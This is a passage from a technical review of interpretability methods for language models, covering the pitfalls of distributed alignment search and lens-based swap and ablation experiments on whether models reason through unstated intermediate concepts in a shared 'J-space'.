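An explanation can also be right for only some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to judge statements of the form "(A and B) or C". DAS seemed to find the final answer at an early position, with 78% accuracy. To see where this explanation held, they linked two inputs if swapping activations between them gave the predicted results in both directions, then looked for large groups in which almost all inputs were linked to each other.

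In the main group, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the answer depended only on C. The position evidently tracked C and not the answer. If each condition is true half the time, a position that carries only C would score 81%, close to the observed 78%. A position that carries only part of a summary can therefore score well enough on average to be mistaken for one that carries all of it. Repeating the procedure led the researchers to add "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, and then A.

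### Activations the model never produces

The diagonal swap created the activation (0, 1), which no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is a common problem. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. With enough swaps, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. The researchers also found that three common methods, including Boundless DAS, moved activations away from their normal distribution.

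Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues call others "pernicious" because they activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) is meant to separate the two automatically. It flags activations that are statistically far from normal, and labels them pernicious if the swap changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. But a genuine swap should also have a large effect, so this rule can label good evidence pernicious.

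In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested such methods on cases where the truth is known. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, but some swaps activate them. Switching the pathways off shows which successful swaps depended on them.

One task was to predict "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". With the three more detectable kinds of planted pathway, DAS produced the predicted answer in GPT-2 about 90% of the time, and at least 90% of these successes came mainly from the planted pathway. High interchange accuracy therefore doesn't rule out the fault that Makelov and colleagues described. On subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2's own signal is strong, at most 7% of successes came mainly from the planted pathway. These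 results show that DAS can fail in this way, but they don't measure how often models contain such pathways naturally.

Distance from normal activations did not reliably identify misleading swaps. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest normal activation separated swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism from genuine successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was below chance because the misleading swaps tended to be closer to normal activations. For the type of distance that *reward-lens* uses, the AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks.

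### Controls for each fault

Testing on new inputs exposes maps that have memorised their training data. Sutter and colleagues' complex map had low accuracy when they used different names for training and testing. However, this control doesn't detect dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still shifted the margin on new names, objects and sentence templates. Researchers who keep adding tests as results come in also need statistics that allow for this, which Asiaee (2026) aims to provide in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

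Running DAS on an untrained copy of the network shows how much the search can achieve by itself. Geiger and colleagues tested this on random networks with 16-dimensional inputs. DAS couldn't beat chance when the hidden layer was small, but its accuracy rose when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. Language models are wide, so the useful measure is the difference in accuracy between the trained and untrained models. Even a large difference doesn't rule out a dormant pathway that exists only in the trained model.

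To check whether a swap works merely by disturbing the model, researchers can add a random vector of the same length as the change the swap made. If the answer changes just as often, the content of the swap didn't matter. This test is easy to pass because most random directions have little effect in a large model. A stricter test is to transplant an activation that differs in everything except the variable, as Quirke did with the addition heads.

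The best available practice for choosing a map is to report how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even before the model had learned the indirect-object task. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, which makes it the more informative of the two. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

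None of these controls shows that later components normally read the variable. To test this, Makelov and colleagues examined the heads that should read the residual-stream direction they had learned. They calculated which direction would most shift the name-mover heads' attention from one name to the other, and found that its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78. They also found that the S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction. This is much better evidence of downstream use than the swap alone, but the analysis was possible only because earlier work had identified the heads.

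Liu and Chen's test of downstream use doesn't require knowing the circuit. After a successful swap, they rerun the model while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer. If much of the margin disappears, the answer depended on abnormal activity. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, the test detected swaps that had succeeded through the wrong mechanism with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00.

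They also trained DAS in GPT-2 with a penalty for abnormal downstream activity. On the pronoun task, for the same kinds of pathway, the share of successes that came mainly from a planted pathway fell from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the genuine directions, nearly all of its remaining successes used the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

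In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary swaps depended on out-of-range neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers barred DAS from using the direction it had first found or the strongest direction of variation. DAS then rarely succeeded on subject-verb agreement, but 49 of its 154 successes depended on out-of-range neurons. These may be natural examples of the fault, although later layers that compensate for the restriction could distort the measurement.

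The check behind the reassuring figure for ordinary swaps caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes when a planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal. Comparing whole patterns of neuron activity with normal ones worked better in the Pythia models, but no method was reliable for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task.

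## Whether unspoken concepts carry multi-step reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a person would think of a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. A language model can answer "8" without writing "spider". It may have taken the same two steps internally, or it may have learned a direct association between spinning webs and the number eight. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" partway through its computation can help distinguish the two, because the answer should change to "6" if the model works it out from "spider".

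### Studies of two-step recall from 2024

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They changed the prompt so that its description pointed to Wonder instead of someone else, and checked whether the model's internal recall of Wonder increased. They then tested whether increasing this recall made the model use its knowledge of Wonder's mother more. The evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. For some types of relation, the two-step route appeared in more than 80% of prompts. Only the first step became clearer in larger models.

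A right answer can also come from a shortcut, such as training texts that mention the song and the singer's mother together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested 41 models on questions meant to rule this out. The best two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had success rates of only 8.4% and 7.6%. Their rates were 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country, but 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. These models are now old, so the overall rates don't describe current ones, but the gap is a good reason not to generalise from examples about countries.

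Even when a model uses no shortcuts, a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) points out that a model could work one step at a time or encode the combined relation directly, as if "mother of the singer of" were one relation. The swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku was earlier evidence for separate steps, but it required a trained dictionary and features that researchers had grouped by hand.

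### Exchanging spider for ant

Gurnee and colleagues did a similar experiment with the Jacobian lens, which gives every vocabulary word a direction based on its average effect on the model's output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers while the model processes the question about webs. To exchange it for "ant", they put the two words' directions into the columns of a matrix V and calculated

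c = V⁺ h

new h = h + V (swapped c − c)

h is the activation, and V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, finds how much of each direction best accounts for h. Suppose both directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, and h contains 3.0 of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant". A plain dot product with "ant" would give 1.7, of which 1.5 comes from the overlap with "spider". The pseudoinverse recovers 3.0 and 0.2, so after the swap h contains 0.2 of "spider" and 3.0 of "ant". The swap doesn't change the part of h that is perpendicular to both directions.

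After this swap, at all token positions, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Similar swaps worked in three other kinds of task:

- A couplet began "The soldier marched into the night," and the model planned to end the next line with "fight". Exchanging "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.
- Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big". Exchanging the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".
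- In a choice between A and B, the prompt described whether the last choice had made the model happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt, and exchanging these strategies reversed the choice.

The researchers also tested 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping the true intermediate concept for a random one from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the top answer in 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions worked much less often in all three models.

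Changing an intermediate step is more informative than changing a direct report. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport and then named it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered, and replacing it with "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents this as evidence that what the lens reads affects the model's output and doesn't just track it. That is correct, but the test is easy to pass, because the "Rugby" direction is by definition one that tends to make the model output "Rugby". The "ant" direction tends to make the model output "ant", yet the model answered "6", so some later part of the model must have turned "ant" into "6", unless the direction already contained the answer.

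### Does the direction already contain the answer?

The word "spider" often appears near "eight", so the "spider" direction could include a little of "eight", and "ant" a little of "six". The swap would then insert the answer along with the animal. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

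Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* raises a subtler version of this objection. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might work out in parallel that the answer is a capital and that it is related to France. If "Paris" is roughly a general "Frenchness" direction plus a "capital city" direction, adding the two gives the answer without a separate step for the country. Swapping France for another country would still change the answer. But France and Paris would share the "Frenchness" direction, so swapping either should be about equally effective. In Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept was much more effective than swapping the answer, and Nanda considers this explanation unlikely there.

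In the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, by contrast, swapping the answer worked better, so the results for two-step facts could come from shared directions of this kind. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris. The multilingual swaps did replicate. Neuronpedia reports that a Qwen model answers the spider question without writing any reasoning first. The model therefore gets the answer internally, but this alone doesn't show that it does so in two steps.

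Arithmetic provides a test in which the inserted direction can't simply contain the answer. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model that works step by step should compute 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, the lens ranked 21 first at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues inserted the number 63 in place of different intermediate values:

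| Swap | Calculation that should follow | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 replaced with 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 replaced with 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |

Each swap greatly raised the probability of the implied answer. The inserted number is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the model does with it. The lens also showed the word "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. This is only one problem, but it is some of the study's best evidence that later parts of the model compute with the inserted concept.

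The researchers also checked the order of the steps without using lens directions. They averaged Opus 4.5's activations separately for prompts with different intermediate values, then added the difference between two averages at a single layer. Changing 21 altered the answer at around 71% of the depth, changing 42 at around 79%, and changing the final value only in the last few layers. Nanda finds the agreement between the two methods persuasive because the second doesn't depend on the lens.

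The words found by the lens show some of the calculation's intermediate results, but much less of the process that produces them. Replacing the original numbers 4 and 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, the set of activations that a few lens directions can express. Replacing 7 had a partial effect. When Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph from lens directions, most of the influence on the output came from the parts that the lens left unexplained.

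### Probes made without the lens

Relying on the lens might also bias the evidence. The lens identifies directions that affect the output, so it could miss other representations of "spider" that matter just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediate concepts.

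They split each probe into a J-space part, made of up to 25 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part usually explained only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. They then swapped one concept for another along each part, using 90 two-step prompts. In another condition, they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the unmodified run.

| What they exchanged | Answers that changed as predicted |
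|---|---|
| The words' lens directions | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The remainder contains most of the variance but has much less effect on the answer. The clamped condition suggests that most of this effect comes from later layers, which use the remainder to recompute the concept and write it into the J-space. These results are considerably better evidence than the word swaps alone, because the researchers found the concept without the lens.

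The lens still determines how the probe is split, and it favours directions to which later layers respond strongly, so it is unsurprising that the J-space part is more effective for its size. Clamping also keeps the signal for the original concept in place. If later layers combined evidence from inside and outside the J-space, that signal would help restore the original answer. The fall from 28% to 6% therefore shows that the remainder's effect depends on the J-space, but not that later layers read the concept only from there.

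The difference was clearer when the model reported a concept directly. In the experiment where the model chooses an item from a category, the researchers swapped parts of concept vectors, each derived from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name. They made all the swaps the same size. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 5%, and in none when the J-space coordinates were clamped. The J-space part contained a median of only 6 to 7% of these vectors' variance.

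Lens directions also avoid the disconnected components that can make swaps with distributed alignment search misleading, because a coordinate that affects no later component has a slope of zero. A lens direction could still combine a coordinate the model uses with a dormant one, so it would be worth checking for abnormal activity after a swap.

### Where the swaps fail

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model can use the same intermediate result for several purposes. They swapped the model's representation of France for that of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. This shows that different parts of the model can use the same representation of a country, but not that they read it from a single place. The researchers made the swap at every token and across a band of layers, so it would have changed several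 copies at once if they used the same direction. Anthropic therefore goes too far in arguing that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

The larger experiment was much less successful than this example. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps per question. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. Animal swaps rarely worked. Most failed swaps left the original answer on top, though the expected answer often moved up the ranking.

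Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101 successes. In the invented spider example, the doubled swap would subtract 5.6 of "spider" and add 5.6 of "ant", instead of 2.8 each, leaving −2.6 of "spider" and 5.8 of "ant". The extra successes suggest that some of the original swaps changed the right direction by too little. But they are weaker evidence about normal reasoning, because the model may never produce such values itself.

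Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. This is expected if the swap changes a representation that the model is using, since there is then little to exchange, but it doesn't explain how the model answers in those cases. Gurnee and colleagues consider two explanations for number words. The model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not line up with the directions for number words. Swapping 21 and 42 did work in the arithmetic problem, so at least some numbers do pass through lens directions.

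Some other failures occur because the lens's vocabulary contains only single tokens. Swapping the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" doesn't work, but swapping the two names' template-lens directions changed the model's answer from Russian to German in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Across 112 pairs of concepts, ordinary lens swaps worked less often for names of more than one token, while template-lens swaps did not show this drop. A failed lens swap is therefore poor evidence that the model skipped the intermediate step.

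### A readable word that the task doesn't use

A lens readout can also show a word that is present but that the model doesn't use for the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and gave it tasks that all depend on the language. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task. They then exchanged "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
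|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, reports and inferences changed on nearly every trial, while continuing the text and detecting an odd sentence were largely unaffected. A lens readout or a probe would have detected the language in every case, so neither could have revealed this difference between the tasks.

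However, the swap covered only the question. To continue the passage, the model can attend directly to the Spanish words, whose activations didn't change and could include a J-space representation of "Spanish". The experiment shows that continuation doesn't depend on the word "Spanish" at the question, but it doesn't rule out that continuation uses the J-space elsewhere. Swapping the language throughout the passage as well would be a stronger test.

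Line length differs in that numbers appear in the lens only when a question requires the count. When Sonnet 4.5 just continued the text, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change where the line broke. That result adds little evidence, since there were hardly any number words to swap. When the model had to give the length, the same swap changed its answer from "46" to "65". When it had to give only the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The results held across eleven passages. The successful swaps show that the model uses the number words when it has to report the count or work with it.

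Conversely, a word can appear in the lens without a change in the underlying property. When the model was asked to imagine that JavaScript code was written in Python, "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, stayed near its normal value. Real Python code did move the probe. The same pattern appeared when the model was asked to imagine a different tense, part of speech or capitalisation. A real past-tense sentence strongly activated the probe for tense, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

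A model can use its representation of the same word differently at different depths. One prompt described croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction from layers 38 to 54% of the way through the model barely affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name another country. Removing the direction at 75 to 92% of the depth made "France" less likely in both cases. Removing a different country's direction from the earlier layers had a smaller effect on avoidance. Across 63 such items, the earlier representation seems to help the model avoid the word, and the later one helps it say the word.

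### Removing the J-space

If the J-space holds intermediate steps in general, removing it should damage multi-step reasoning more than other abilities. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions across a band of layers. They left in place any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so the ablation wouldn't simply prevent the model from giving its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

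The heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from almost perfect to near zero. The model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Where they changed, the model often lost a conclusion it had drawn from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and gave a more generic continuation.

The researchers then compared fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation left the following at or near normal performance:

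- multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
- picking the odd word out of a group
- finding an answer within a passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Performance fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translation and sonnet writing.

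Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. But nearly all the spared tasks let the model choose or copy an answer, while the damaged ones generally require it to produce one. Trivia questions and MMLU both test factual recall, yet the ablation lowered performance only on the trivia questions. The ablation exempts likely next tokens but not words the model plans to use a little later, so it could damage a translation or a sonnet by removing those words. Giving the two-step questions as multiple choice would help show whether the ablation disrupts the intermediate step or the production of an answer.

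On GSM8K, ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that a model writing out its steps keeps its intermediate results in the text instead of in the J-space, which fits the results for two-step questions. The exemption for likely next tokens probably contributes too. When the model is about to write an intermediate number, that number is among its likely next tokens, so the ablation doesn't remove it.

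The evidence for necessity is therefore strongest for two-step questions, where targeted swaps and broad ablation support the same conclusion. Removing the J-space also has selective effects on the other tasks, but this doesn't show that the model loses the same kind of intermediate step in each one.

### Is the J-space a global workspace?

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the brain as specialised processors that work mostly in isolation. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the processors. According to the theory, this is the information that people can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar role in a language model because the model can report its contents, change them on request, reason with them and use them for different tasks, while much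 other processing continues without them. They don't claim that the model has the brain's full architecture.

They also cite the synergistic core in the middle layers of language models as an earlier, partial observation of such a structure. The main overlap between the two findings is that both concern the middle layers. The synergy scores didn't show what content was represented, while the lens swaps change a named concept and let researchers predict a particular answer. Nobody has shown that the highly synergistic heads write to or read from the J-space.

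Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, see close parallels between the J-space and the human workspace, but also important differences. Recurrent loops sustain information in the brain's workspace, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. The layers and written text may partly make up for the lack of loops, since both allow a series of steps. The brain's workspace probably also relies on specialised neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same vectors that hold everything else.

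Entry to the J-space may also be all-or-nothing, as the theory predicts for the brain. The abrupt switch between blended countries fits this prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that the middle layers usually represented one country or the other, even with the most ambiguous blends. There was also some competition between concepts. The result of a silent calculation reached the lens's top five in 95% of trials when the model had only that task, but in 72% when it also had to represent another concept. These findings are consistent with a limited workspace, but Dehaene and Naccache say it is still unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human one.

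They also proposed an experiment based on a form of conditioning in which people must connect two events across a delay. For language models, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", and the number of words in between varies. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the prediction when the gap was long but not when the words were adjacent. This usefully adds to the two-step questions because it varies how long the model needs the information while keeping the association simple.

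Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can conflate. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that the stream also connects specialised modules, as in the original theory. They consider the evidence for the weakest claim strong and the evidence for a unified stream suggestive. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they have no evidence that the stream connects specialised modules.

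This distinction matters for multi-step reasoning, apart from any question about consciousness. Representations used for arithmetic and for poetry could both be readable through the lens while having little influence on each other. The lens finds directions with large effects on the output, so it could group the two kinds of representation even if they work through separate mechanisms. The arithmetic swaps are evidence that some J-space contents determine later ones, but a unified stream would require this kind of influence across many tasks.

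Butlin and colleagues also distinguish access to information from subjective experience. They think the results should modestly raise the probability that language models have experiences, but remain highly uncertain. In a related test, removing the J-space made several Claude models use flatter, more mechanical language to describe both their own experiences and another person's feelings. The ablation evidently affects how models write about experience in general, so it isn't evidence about whether they have any.

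Nanda takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain and offers a simpler reason for such representations to exist. If many parts of a model can produce the concept "basketball" and many others can use it, a consistent direction connects them without a separate link for every pair. A concept that only one part produces and only one other part uses may not use the shared direction. This would explain why the J-space contains only some intermediate steps, but it doesn't predict which ones. Gurnee and colleagues haven't found the mechanism that puts a concept into the J-space, and they can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space.
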